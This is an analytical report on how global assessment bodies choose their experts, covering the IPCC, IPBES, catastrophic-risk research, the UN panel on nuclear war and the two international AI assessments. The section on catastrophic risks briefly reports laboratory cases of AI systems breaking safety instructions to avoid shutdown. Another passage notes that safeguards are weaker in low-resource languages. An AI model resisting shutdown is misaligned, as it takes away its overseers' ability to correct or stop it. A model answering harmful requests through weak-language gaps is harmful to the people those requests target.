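The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development, which ran from 2003 to 2008, came closer to a test of inclusive design. It involved more than 400 scientists and was designed to be more participatory than earlier assessments led by northern experts. *The politics of global assessments*, a journal article about it, examines whether alternative voices were really heard. Nearly 60 governments approved its report in 2008, but the United States, Canada and Australia did not fully endorse it, and the seed companies Monsanto and Syngenta had already withdrawn. Their objections were partly about how the report treated biotechnology and trade. A process that seems fairer to small farmers and their allies can therefore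 lose the support of powerful governments and companies.

El Niño forecasts offer more encouraging evidence. From 1994, a centre for the US-affiliated Pacific islands brought climate modellers together with local managers of water, farming and emergencies. The managers explained what they needed to know, supplied local rainfall and river data, and received forecasts for places they knew. Cash and colleagues report that the managers found the forecasts credible and the process legitimate. Southern Africa had no such centre, and an institute at Columbia University in New York that tried to do part of the job struggled because it was foreign. The comparison is imperfect, because the islands already had close ties to American agencies. Still, the Pacific managers had years of regular contact with the modellers and could see their own data in the results, which is much more than a government gets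 when its scientist attends four author meetings.

### Do quotas displace better experts?

Opponents of quotas worry mainly about the quality of the report. A chapter team has few places, and reserving one for a particular country's scientist may keep out somebody who knows more. Poor countries would also suffer from a weaker report, perhaps more than rich countries, which can commission their own. Some lead authors have complained that colleagues the IPCC appointed for balance were not competent.

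Supporters reply that publication scores partly reflect resources such as money, time and good English, and so can miss people who know a region well. This is a good argument against relying on scores alone, but the scores still have some value, since someone who has published 40 papers on glaciers almost certainly knows a lot about the subject.

How much a quota costs depends on how closely the score tracks the knowledge that a chapter needs. Take an invented example, a chapter on farming with four places and six candidates. A, B, C and D work in rich countries and have publication scores of 90, 85, 80 and 75. E and F work in developing countries and score 60 and 45. Going by score alone, the selectors would appoint A to D. If they reserve one place, E replaces D. If they reserve two, F also replaces C. The table gives the useful knowledge that the team loses, in points on the same scale:

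| Hypothetical assumption | Loss with one reserved place | Loss with two reserved places |
|---|---|---|
| The score measures useful knowledge exactly | 15 | 50 |
| A one-point gap in score means a half-point gap in useful knowledge | 7.5 | 25 |
| The same, but E and F each know 10 points more than their scores suggest | −2.5 (a gain) | 5 |

If the score is an exact measure, critics are right that the quota makes the team much worse. If the score is a rough guide and understates what E and F know, replacing D with E improves the team slightly, but replacing C with F still makes it worse because their scores are so far apart.

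The ten points are made up, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. The real figure could be negative in a country where the ministry nominates a loyal official who knows little about the subject. The example also adds up the members' knowledge on the assumption that none of it overlaps. If A to D have all read the same literature, E may add more than the table shows.

The effect of a quota also depends on who gets nominated. If the selectors had found a second developing-country candidate as strong as E, reserving two places would have produced a small gain under the third assumption. Improving nominations before raising the minimum would answer much of the objection. Selectors could also test for relevant knowledge more directly, such as by asking each candidate which evidence on a region the previous report had missed. They would probably learn more from a short answer than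 from an h-index.

### Equal regional seats at IPBES

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012 to do for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. IPBES has a firmer rule on geography than the IPCC. Its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which oversees the science and selects assessment authors, has 25 members, five from each of the UN's five regions. The IPCC has only a low minimum of developing-country authors for each chapter team. Its chair, Jim Skea, told African Arguments that the IPCC aims for a 50/50 balance between developed and developing countries in author teams and meetings, but no chapter has to meet that target.

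The regional seats at IPBES are for the experts who choose authors. This panel must also consider regional balance among the authors, but no share is fixed. The closest equivalent at the IPCC is the Bureau, which also has seats for each region, though in unequal numbers. According to Skea, nearly two thirds of the Bureau's 34 members come from developing countries. On the IPBES panel, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Asia-Pacific together hold 15 of the 25 seats, or 60%, but experts from Japan or South Korea could fill some of those. So the two bodies have a similar balance among the people who choose authors.

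Giving each region the same number of seats also achieves only rough equality. Eastern Europe has as many seats as Africa, which has more than twice as many countries. Asia-Pacific has over half the world's people but a fifth of the seats. The rule doesn't guarantee a place for the poorest countries, and a region could fill all its seats from its richest members. Skea named diversity within regions as one of the IPCC's current priorities, and IPBES has the same problem.

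Jasper Montana and Maud Borie examined the early membership of the IPBES panel and found that fixed seats had secured regional balance, but that men and natural scientists were still overrepresented. Each region's governments nominate their own candidates, and no region is responsible for the mix of the whole panel. A rule on one kind of diversity does little for other kinds unless someone can return the list of candidates for changes.

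IPBES has also gone further than the IPCC in drawing on different kinds of knowledge. *Knowing like a global expert organization*, which compares the two bodies, contrasts the IPCC's attempt to offer a single view from nowhere in particular with IPBES's effort to combine views from many places. IPBES has made Indigenous and local knowledge part of its formal work, for example. That probably owes more to its mandate and working methods than to the five seats per region, since a conventional ecologist can hold a regional seat.

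None of this shows whether equal seats have made governments trust IPBES more. A government that distrusts its own foreign-trained scientists, as some Brazilian officials did, would have little reason to trust a panel member from elsewhere in its region. IPBES could ask its member governments, and compare the answers from countries that have held a seat with those from neighbours that have not.

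## The geography of existential and catastrophic-risk research

Research on global catastrophes has no nomination process or reserved seats, so publication counts are the best guide to who takes part. By that measure, the field is much narrower than climate assessment. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of its publications, while people working in those two countries hold about 17% of the author places on AR7. Small organisations in Latin America and Africa, and two international bodies, have tried to bring in others. But the closest equivalent to an IPCC for a global catastrophe, a UN panel on nuclear war, came out of disarmament diplomacy.

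### Counting the field

The 60% figure comes from Jehn, Engler and colleagues' *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025). In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for documents containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They then used a method called bibliographic coupling, which links documents that cite the same works. The more references two documents share, the stronger their link.

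Software sorted the linked documents into clusters. The researchers dropped the clusters that most of the team judged irrelevant, such as those on the "existential risk" an illness poses to a patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, on subjects including AI, climate change, pandemics and food security.

The field is small but growing, from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, although these counts still include some irrelevant papers. Around a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI. The United States and Britain contribute the most, followed by Germany, Australia and Canada, and very few authors work outside the OECD.

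Sundaram and Mani (2025) give figures for poorer regions in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. They searched the commercial database Scopus and found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk" up to 2024.

| Where authors work | Share of publications |
|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 64.8% |
| Other European countries | 38.8% |
| Southern and Southeast Asia | 3.6% |
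| South America | 3.4% |
| Africa | 1.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, probably because a paper with authors in two regions counts towards both. Africa's share is about six papers.

A few people also write a large part of the literature. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most, and all ten of the most prolific authors are men. Many of these ten work or used to work at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has closed. Authorship is most concentrated in the clusters on food security and the field's basic concepts. No small group writes most of the papers in the other clusters.

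Jehn and colleagues think this makes it hard for researchers elsewhere to get started. The few regular conferences, such as those at Stanford and Cambridge, are almost all in the United States and Britain. A climate scientist in Accra whose focal point ignores them can at least seek nomination another way, but someone there who wants to study human extinction has few possible employers, most of them abroad.

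### What an English-language search misses

These counts include only research that uses the field's English vocabulary. A Spanish article on *riesgos catastróficos globales* would appear in the OpenAlex search only if its title, abstract or text also contained one of the two English phrases.

The coupling method may add to the bias. It excluded roughly half of the documents found because their references overlapped too little with those of the main group. A Brazilian study of drought and food supply that cited mostly Portuguese-language sources could easily have been excluded. Jehn and colleagues looked through the excluded documents by hand and discussed a small selection, but they calculated the country shares only from the clustered documents.

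The search also missed relevant work by people who do not use the labels. For decades, scientists have studied nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, without calling it a global catastrophic risk. A group at the University of Helsinki studies food shocks large enough to count as global catastrophic risks. The search did not find one of Jehn's own studies, on seaweed as food after a nuclear war, because it uses neither label.

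Much research on existential and catastrophic risk is never published in a journal. Researchers post it on the Effective Altruism Forum and the AI Alignment Forum or circulate it as Google Docs. The people who write there are probably at least as concentrated in the United States and Britain as those who publish in journals, so counting them might raise the two countries' share.

The 60% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for the community that calls its subject existential or global catastrophic risk, but the American and British share of all useful research on such catastrophes is probably lower. Some of the missing researchers may already work in agriculture, volcanology or public health, and inviting them to take part would be quicker than training new ones.

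The people who made these counts work in the field themselves. Sundaram works at the Cambridge centre and co-wrote both reviews. Luke Kemp, who also co-wrote the OpenAlex review, had already criticised the field for being unrepresentative. However, the two databases give similar results, and it would be surprising for Cambridge researchers to be biased against their own region.

### Who should decide which risks are worth taking

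Kemp's criticism appeared in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a paper he wrote with Carla Zoe Cremer, who was then at the Oxford institute. They observe that most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area and depends heavily on a few very rich donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given the Oxford institute more than $14 million. It also paid for the OpenAlex review that documents the field's narrowness.

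They argue that this matters because reducing one danger often means accepting another. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that constant worldwide surveillance might be needed to stop individuals from using some future technology to destroy civilisation. Some people would accept that, and others would consider it a catastrophe in itself. Similarly, a country could respond to dangerous AI by funding safety research or by halting development. Experts can estimate the effects of each choice, but choosing between them depends on values, and everyone would bear the consequences.

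Cremer and Kemp want researchers to send policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate, and then to wait for approval from a wider public. They also want the field to recruit people with different backgrounds and beliefs. They expect that the people at risk would then have a say, diverse groups would make fewer mistakes, and voters would block extreme measures. Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished the argument as a book chapter.

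Cremer and Kemp reject the reply that these scholars only explore ideas while governments make the decisions. They argue that the scholars seek influence and have gained it. A report by the UN Secretary-General discussed existential risks, and Boris Johnson cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord while he was Britain's prime minister. This argument is good for researchers who advise governments, but weaker for philosophers whose work ministers don't read.

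Another reply is that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, so nobody needs an assembly to decide whether to deflect an asteroid. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this, but they think people disagree about the other outcomes that some researchers call existential, such as a future in which humanity survives but technology stops advancing.

Their claim that diverse groups make fewer mistakes is weaker. It relies partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the result is trivial and has little bearing on real groups. The result also assumes that everyone can recognise a better answer when somebody finds one. Researchers who estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe rarely get feedback that shows which estimate is better.

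Public caution can also do harm. Cremer and Kemp mention the complaint that citizens are too wary of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. An assembly that rejected both could make climate change or a famine harder to manage.

The case for broader participation is stronger for choosing between remedies than for estimating probabilities. An assembly has a better claim than a small institute to decide how much surveillance people should accept, but it has no special insight into how often large volcanoes erupt.

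Assemblies alone would not make the field more geographically diverse, either. Governments usually hold them for their own citizens, so a British assembly on AI would include nobody living in Bangladesh. Recruiting abroad would add countries but not necessarily perspectives, since ten people from ten countries may all have trained at Oxford and share a similar outlook.

A UN survey gives some idea of whether people elsewhere would choose different priorities. For the 2026 Global Risk Report, about 1,300 people from governments, companies, universities and other organisations rated 28 risks between February and April. According to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk*, large-scale war and geopolitical tension were among the top ten risks in all seven regions. Weapons of mass destruction were in the top ten in sub-Saharan Africa, Oceania, and central and southern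 Asia. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* reported that respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean were more concerned about inequality, disinformation and climate change.

Regions therefore agree on many of the top risks but differ on lower-ranked ones. Respondents overall rated the failure to act on climate change as the most important risk, while catastrophe researchers write most about AI. But the survey measures perceptions, mostly those of professionals, so it provides little evidence about what farmers in Malawi fear or how likely any of these risks is.

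### Organisations in Latin America, Africa and Asia

Sundaram and Mani name one organisation that has recently tried to widen the field, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a think tank focused on Latin American perspectives. Working in Spanish should help it reach officials in the region who would not read a Cambridge paper, as it helped LA RED do with disaster research.

Some research questions are also specific to Latin America. The cooling after a huge volcanic eruption would be worse in the northern hemisphere, so other countries might depend on food from Argentina and Brazil. Researchers would need to work out how much food the two countries could grow in a colder climate and whether their governments would allow exports. Local researchers are well placed to study both questions because they know the region's farming and politics.

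Sundaram and Mani also write that no institution in Asia or Africa explicitly focuses on global catastrophic or existential risk. But their appendix lists two Asian institutes among the university institutes mainly dedicated to such risks, a graduate school in human survivability at Kyoto University and a centre for philosophy and the future of humanity at Peking University. They may not have counted these as explicitly focused on the field because neither name includes its usual terms.

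The appendix does not list the ILINA Program in Kenya, which trains African researchers and concentrates on AI. A programme like this can let a graduate in Nairobi enter the field without first getting a visa and a place at Oxford. Whether it broadens the field's ideas as well as its membership will depend on who sets the research questions. If its graduates can find jobs only in Britain or California, many of them will leave Africa.

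Jehn and colleagues want funders to pay for regional research hubs and for researchers outside the countries that now dominate the field. Such hubs would depend on outside money, as Periperi U did, but catastrophic-risk research has fewer donors than disaster research.

### The UN's study of hazards that escalate

UNDRR and the International Science Council, a global association of scientific bodies, have involved a wider group of experts in a different way. In 2020 they drew up a list of 302 hazards, from floods to computer viruses. They and several partners then asked specialists which of these could grow into a global catastrophe. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Sundaram and Mani wrote their review as background for this study, but it was not published until May 2025.

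The survey went to expert groups linked to UNDRR, and the study used 254 responses from several regions. The researchers ranked hazards by how far respondents agreed. All 26 people who rated international armed conflict thought it could escalate. For flash floods, 38 thought so and 39 did not. The ten hazards with the most agreement included pandemics, nuclear war and volcanic gases, which existential-risk researchers already study, as well as antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms, which they usually leave out.

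Asteroid impacts, a standard topic in the field, were not among the ten. Respondents pointed out that the original list of 302 had no proper place for climate change or AI.

A different group of experts thus produced a different list. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to geography, because these respondents also came from other professions. A marine biologist in Norway might worry about algal blooms as much as one in Chile. The ranking is also fragile, because each hazard needed only five responses to count, so five enthusiastic specialists could put their own subject at the top.

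The seven people who wrote the study all worked for organisations in Switzerland, France or Britain. The Simon Institute employed two of them and paid for the survey and the literature review. Two of the three named reviewers, Shuaib Lwasa of Uganda and Omar-Darío Cardona of Colombia, came from poorer countries. Unlike at the IPCC, the authors were the group drawn from few countries, and experts from elsewhere mostly answered the authors' questions.

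### The UN panel on nuclear war

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted to create the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. Ireland and New Zealand introduced the resolution as part of a coalition of 48 countries, according to *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations* (2025), from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The panel is to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, locally, regionally and worldwide, over periods from days to decades. The UN last conducted such a study in 1988, according to its *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

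Countries without nuclear weapons have good reason to want such a study. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that a nuclear winter could starve up to 5 billion people. The nine nuclear-armed states have fewer than 4 billion inhabitants, so at that upper figure more than a billion of the dead would be from countries without nuclear weapons. Treaties keep these weapons out of Latin America, Africa, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia and central Asia, but would not protect those regions from the smoke and famine caused by a nuclear war elsewhere.

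The panel has 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN's disarmament office published a call for candidates in February 2025, and governments and scientific institutions could also nominate people. A scientist could therefore apply without help from a ministry, as with UNDRR's advisory group. Secretary-General António Guterres chose the members and announced them on 17 July. He also proposed the experts for the UN's 40-member panel on AI, but the General Assembly appointed them.

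The panel's members come from seven fields, including atmospheric science, agriculture, public health and the social sciences, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. That is about three people per field, too few for each of the UN's five regions to have an expert in every field. One member may be both the only African and one of only three agricultural scientists, and so have to represent both the region and the field. The panel can make up for some of this through consultation, because its mandate requires it to hear from a wide range of groups, including affected communities. These could include people who live near former test sites in Kazakhstan or the Pacific.

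The chair, Ana María Cetto Kramis, is a physicist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico and a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1996 she founded Latindex, an index of Latin American and other Iberian-language journals, many of which the big commercial databases leave out. She probably knows better than most people where to find research that an English-language search would miss.

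Her appointment does not make the whole panel balanced, and the members' origins can mislead here as they do at the IPCC. New India Abroad's *Indian origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* welcomed the selection of Manvendra Dubey, an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Sébastien Philippe, another member, works at Princeton. Dubey's job makes it harder to know what serving "in a personal capacity" means, since his employer has a stake in the subject. The job may also give him knowledge that few other climate scientists have.

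Britain, France and Russia, all nuclear powers, voted against the panel, while 144 countries supported it, including China and eight members of NATO, according to UNA-UK, a British group that campaigns for the UN. The three lost the vote in the General Assembly, but under the IPCC's consensus practice, three determined governments could have delayed the decision for years.

Cetto spoke to the Assembly's disarmament committee in October, three months after Guterres named the panel's members. The panel is due to report in 2027. The governments that opposed it control some of the weapons and will find its conclusions easy to dismiss. Countries without these weapons may find the conclusions more useful, either for planning food reserves or for pressing for disarmament.

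## How the two international AI assessments choose their experts

Governments have set up two international assessments of AI but do not have to approve the text of either. The assessments bring in experts from poorer countries in different ways. For the International AI Safety Report, governments from many regions nominate advisers, who comment on drafts by a team whose members mostly work for British and American organisations. On the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI Panel), 40 experts from 37 countries jointly control the text, although many of those from poorer countries work at universities in richer ones.

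The Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. The UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel in August 2025, and the panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

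| Stage | Safety Report (2026) | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate an adviser | Individuals apply, and governments can nominate |
| Selection | The chair leads the writing team, with no stated criteria for choosing it | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Writing | 33 writers and the chair | The 40 members, with help from UN staff |
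| Review | Outside specialists, advisers, companies and civil society groups | No outside review of the first report, but wider consultation to follow |
| Approval | The chair has ultimate responsibility | Broad agreement among members |
| Support | British government staff and Mila, an institute in Quebec | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Frequency | About once a year so far | Once a year, plus shorter briefs |

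### Advisers and writers on the Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits more than 100 contributing experts. The broadest group is the advisory panel of government nominees. Of the 29 countries that nominated someone, 14 are in Africa, Latin America or Asia, not counting Japan, Israel and Türkiye. Only three (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) are in Africa. The United States did not nominate anyone.

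The writing team is much narrower geographically. Of the 33 writers, 11 belong to organisations based in the United States and 11 to ones in Britain. Seven are at institutions in Canada or continental Europe, and three have no clear location. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in China, belongs to an organisation in a developing country. These counts are approximate because some people may live far from their employer's headquarters. But the two-thirds share from American and British organisations is at least as high as in catastrophic-risk research generally.

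The advisers gave only technical feedback, which the writers considered and used as they saw fit, as they did with comments from other reviewers. A Kenyan nominee's role is therefore closer to an IPCC reviewer's than to a lead author's. The IPCC publishes review comments and replies, but the Safety Report does not appear to, so it is hard to tell whether the advisers' feedback changed anything.

A separate group of 24 senior advisers, most of them well-known researchers, also reviewed the draft. At least four work in Brazil, Chile or China. The outside reviewers included a few African organisations, such as the African Centre for Technology Studies, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies know things about their systems that nobody else does, but they have an interest in how the report describes the risks. Publishing their comments would help readers judge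 how much the companies influenced the report.

This arrangement lets a small team write a long technical report quickly and in one voice, and a government that dislikes a finding cannot remove it. Readers also know who is responsible for the text. But a country gains little control over the report by nominating an adviser, and more than 160 UN member states have not nominated anyone.

Britain has more influence over the practical work. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the other five for Mila, which Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright. Britain evidently pays part of the cost, though Bengio and colleagues write that the independent experts had full discretion over the content.

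### The UN's open call

The UN let people apply directly to its AI panel, as it did for its panel on nuclear war. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel has 40 places, so about one applicant in 65 succeeded, compared with nearly one nominee in five for the IPCC's AR7.

The selectors had to consider expertise first, then the mix of disciplines, geography, gender, and the balance between developed and developing countries. They also gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations, though that phrase doesn't specify how much weight the nominations carried. No more than two members could share a nationality. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, and 34 other countries have one each. Nineteen members are women.

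The large number of applications should have made it easier to combine expertise with geographic balance. A selector who needs an African expert on machine learning and has dozens of candidates is likely to find a very good one. But the UN gives no regional breakdown of the applicants, so readers cannot compare success rates across regions or tell whether particular countries hardly applied.

### The vote on the members

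The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but when António Guterres proposed its members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The vote was 117 in favour and two against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

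The American delegate called the panel and the related talks on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, so the objection applies better to what governments might do with its findings.

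Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. It regretted that there had been a vote and repeated the bloc's call for "the fair inclusion of developing countries" in AI governance. China wanted the panel to treat capacity building as a core issue and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Iran also asked for developing countries to have a voice. A panel could include many scientists from developing countries without meeting these governments' demands.

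The American scientists Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado sit on the panel despite their government's objection. American organisations also employ a third of the Safety Report's writers, although the US government nominated no adviser. As in climate science, scientists can take part even when their government stays away. But the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, so its government's rejection of the panel is a bigger problem than Paraguay's.

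### Where the panel's members work

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives each member's nationality and a short biography. The biographies allow a rough count by workplace as well:

| UN regional group | Members by nationality | Members who clearly work there |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 21 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 6 |
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 |
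| Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 |
| In two regions, or unclear | – | 6 |

"Western Europe and others" includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. This group has 38% of the members by nationality but more than half by workplace. The last row contains Ressa, who has posts in both the Philippines and New York, and five members whose biographies give no location.

Africa's share falls the most because four of its eight members are professors in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States. One of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé, also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, so members who work abroad can still have ties to their home country. The three who clearly work in Africa are in Kenya, South Africa and Uganda, and the one in Kenya runs a Microsoft laboratory.

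Again leaving out Japan, Israel and Türkiye, 21 members of the UN panel are citizens of countries in Africa, Latin America or Asia. Ten of them clearly work in those regions. Including all the unclear cases would bring the total to at most 15, or 38% of the panel, compared with 42% of AR7 authors. The panel thus looks as balanced as the IPCC by citizenship but somewhat less balanced by workplace. It is still far broader than the Safety Report's writing team.

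Eight members hold posts at American universities, though the UN lists only two as American. These ties may help the panel understand the most advanced systems, which are mostly built by American companies, but they are less helpful for understanding how a clinic in Senegal uses a chatbot or why it doesn't use one.

### Six weeks to agree on a text

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its first report on 1 July, in time for a UN meeting in Geneva. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

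Some IPCC authors could not take part in online meetings for AR6 because their internet connections failed. This was probably less of a problem for the AI panel, since so many of its members work at well-equipped institutions, but the panel has not published attendance figures. A panel member from Uganda or Chile has more formal power than an adviser to the Safety Report. However, it is unknown how much of the text such members wrote, because the panel lists its members together without showing who drafted which section.

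The report represents a "broad consensus", and members need not endorse every point. At the United Nations launch, Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the group moved towards the centre. The group might therefore have softened or dropped a warning that 30 members accepted and ten did not. The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, so later reports could include both views.

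Ressa also said that national differences were not the hardest part, because scientists from every region looked at the same evidence and came to the same conclusions. That is encouraging, but it is one co-chair's account, given on the day of publication. Members may also have agreed partly because many of them trained or work in the same few countries.

Governments have no vote on the text, and the UN does not review the findings. Bengio told reporters that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the evidence, and gave the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example. People who had seen that process advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. As with UNDRR's global assessment, the drawback is that governments can dismiss the findings more easily.

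Governments still limited what the panel could study. The resolution that created it excludes military uses of AI, so the report does not cover autonomous weapons or the military side of chemical and biological risks. A General Assembly resolution can keep a whole subject out of every report, which is more than a delegation at an IPCC approval session can do.

### Poorer countries and thin evidence

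The preliminary report discusses developing countries at length. It describes an "AI divide" in both access to the technology and the ability to shape it. Citing the UN's trade and development body, the panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13.

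Language is the report's clearest example of the harm this can do. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has changed "smallpox" to "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" to "intravenous insecticides". Safeguards also work less well in languages with little digital text, so a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in one of those languages. Safety tests designed elsewhere could miss local crimes, such as a mobile-money scam in an East African language.

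The panel acknowledges that its evidence is uneven. Most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking settings, and the economic ones focus on large firms and formal jobs. The panel warns that policy based on these studies may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. In its main contrast on jobs, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, but Danish data show almost no effect. Both countries are rich, so neither result reveals much about call-centre staff in Manila, market traders in Lagos or other workers in poorer countries.

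More southern members could not fill these gaps, but they might know of studies that others would miss. The reference list gives slight support for this. Tuka Alhanai, who works in Abu Dhabi, led a cited study on African languages, and Bilal Mateen, from Pakistan, led one on an AI system in primary healthcare that the panel uses as evidence from Kenya. But Anna Korhonen, a Finn at Cambridge, co-wrote a paper that the panel relies on heavily for its claims about neglected languages. Members evidently bring their own literature, wherever they come from, and other authors might have found the same papers.

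### Catastrophic risks in the two reports

Both assessments take catastrophic risks seriously. The UN AI Panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It reports laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and it finds no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the panel considers the size of that risk poorly understood.

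The Safety Report is more detailed, with seven pages on biological and chemical risks and eight on loss of control. The UN report discusses these subjects in scattered paragraphs because it must also cover farming, schools, child safety, human rights and the environment in fewer than 60 pages, including references.

The UN panel focuses more on inequality and less on catastrophe than the Safety Report does, and most of this difference comes from their mandates rather than from the panel's broader membership. The General Assembly asked the panel to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, while the Safety Report now covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. The report's 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio chaired both editions, but he and his colleagues narrowed the scope in 2026 and dropped these subjects, partly to complement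 the UN panel.

In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues also discuss poorer countries, noting that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They treat this mainly as a fact about how AI is spreading, whereas the UN panel asks what it means for a country's independence.

The two assessments are also not independent of each other. Besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany and Balaraman Ravindran of India sit on the UN panel and are listed as authors in the Safety Report. The report also lists Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main claims about risk, including that governments must act before the evidence is complete. Ministers should therefore not treat agreement between the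 two reports as independent confirmation.

### Conflicts of interest and missing rules

Ukraine abstained in the February vote because it saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian member's job. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which the state controls. Other members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, all of which sell AI products.

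Members serve in a personal capacity, promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, and must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. These rules are sensible, but outsiders can check whether members follow them only if the disclosures are public. The UN does not mention a public register in its description of the rules.

One passage in the preliminary report shows why a register would help. The panel writes that an unnamed AI health assistant was 93% accurate in a first assessment of patients, against 85% for a foreign rival. The panel's source is a trade-press article about an assistant that runs on GigaChat, a model from Sberbank's own technology group. There is no evidence that Neznamov chose the example, and the result may be sound, but a reader who knew of the link would want to see an independent test.

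Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The preliminary report describes the schedule, the consensus and the role of UN staff, but not how the members settled disputes or chose which studies to include. The IPCC's written procedures are much more detailed.

The panel's funding is more transparent. Three rich governments (Germany, Japan and Spain) and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, gave money or other help that the panel needed to do its work. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the panel on content. No developing country is among the donors, which is understandable given their budgets but leaves the panel exposed to the same kind of shortfall as the IPCC if a few donors lose interest.

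Reporters at the launch had a different complaint, that the panel makes no recommendations. One asked why it had not proposed an international body to check new AI models before release. Bengio and Ressa replied that recommendations would politicise the science, and that a separate UN forum exists for policy. Ressa added that avoiding them makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. The argument is reasonable, though the United States had voted against the panel before it began writing.

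### The Geneva dialogue and the next reports

That separate forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN member states and has no power to make or enforce rules. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, aiming to make AI governance reflect the priorities of all countries, including those with little AI of their own. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, Guterres named four priorities there: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

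Governments received the 58-page preliminary report less than a week before the meeting. A large ministry could probably have analysed it in that time, but a small one with no AI specialist would have struggled. The panel could help by publishing its next report earlier and holding briefings for countries that ask for them.

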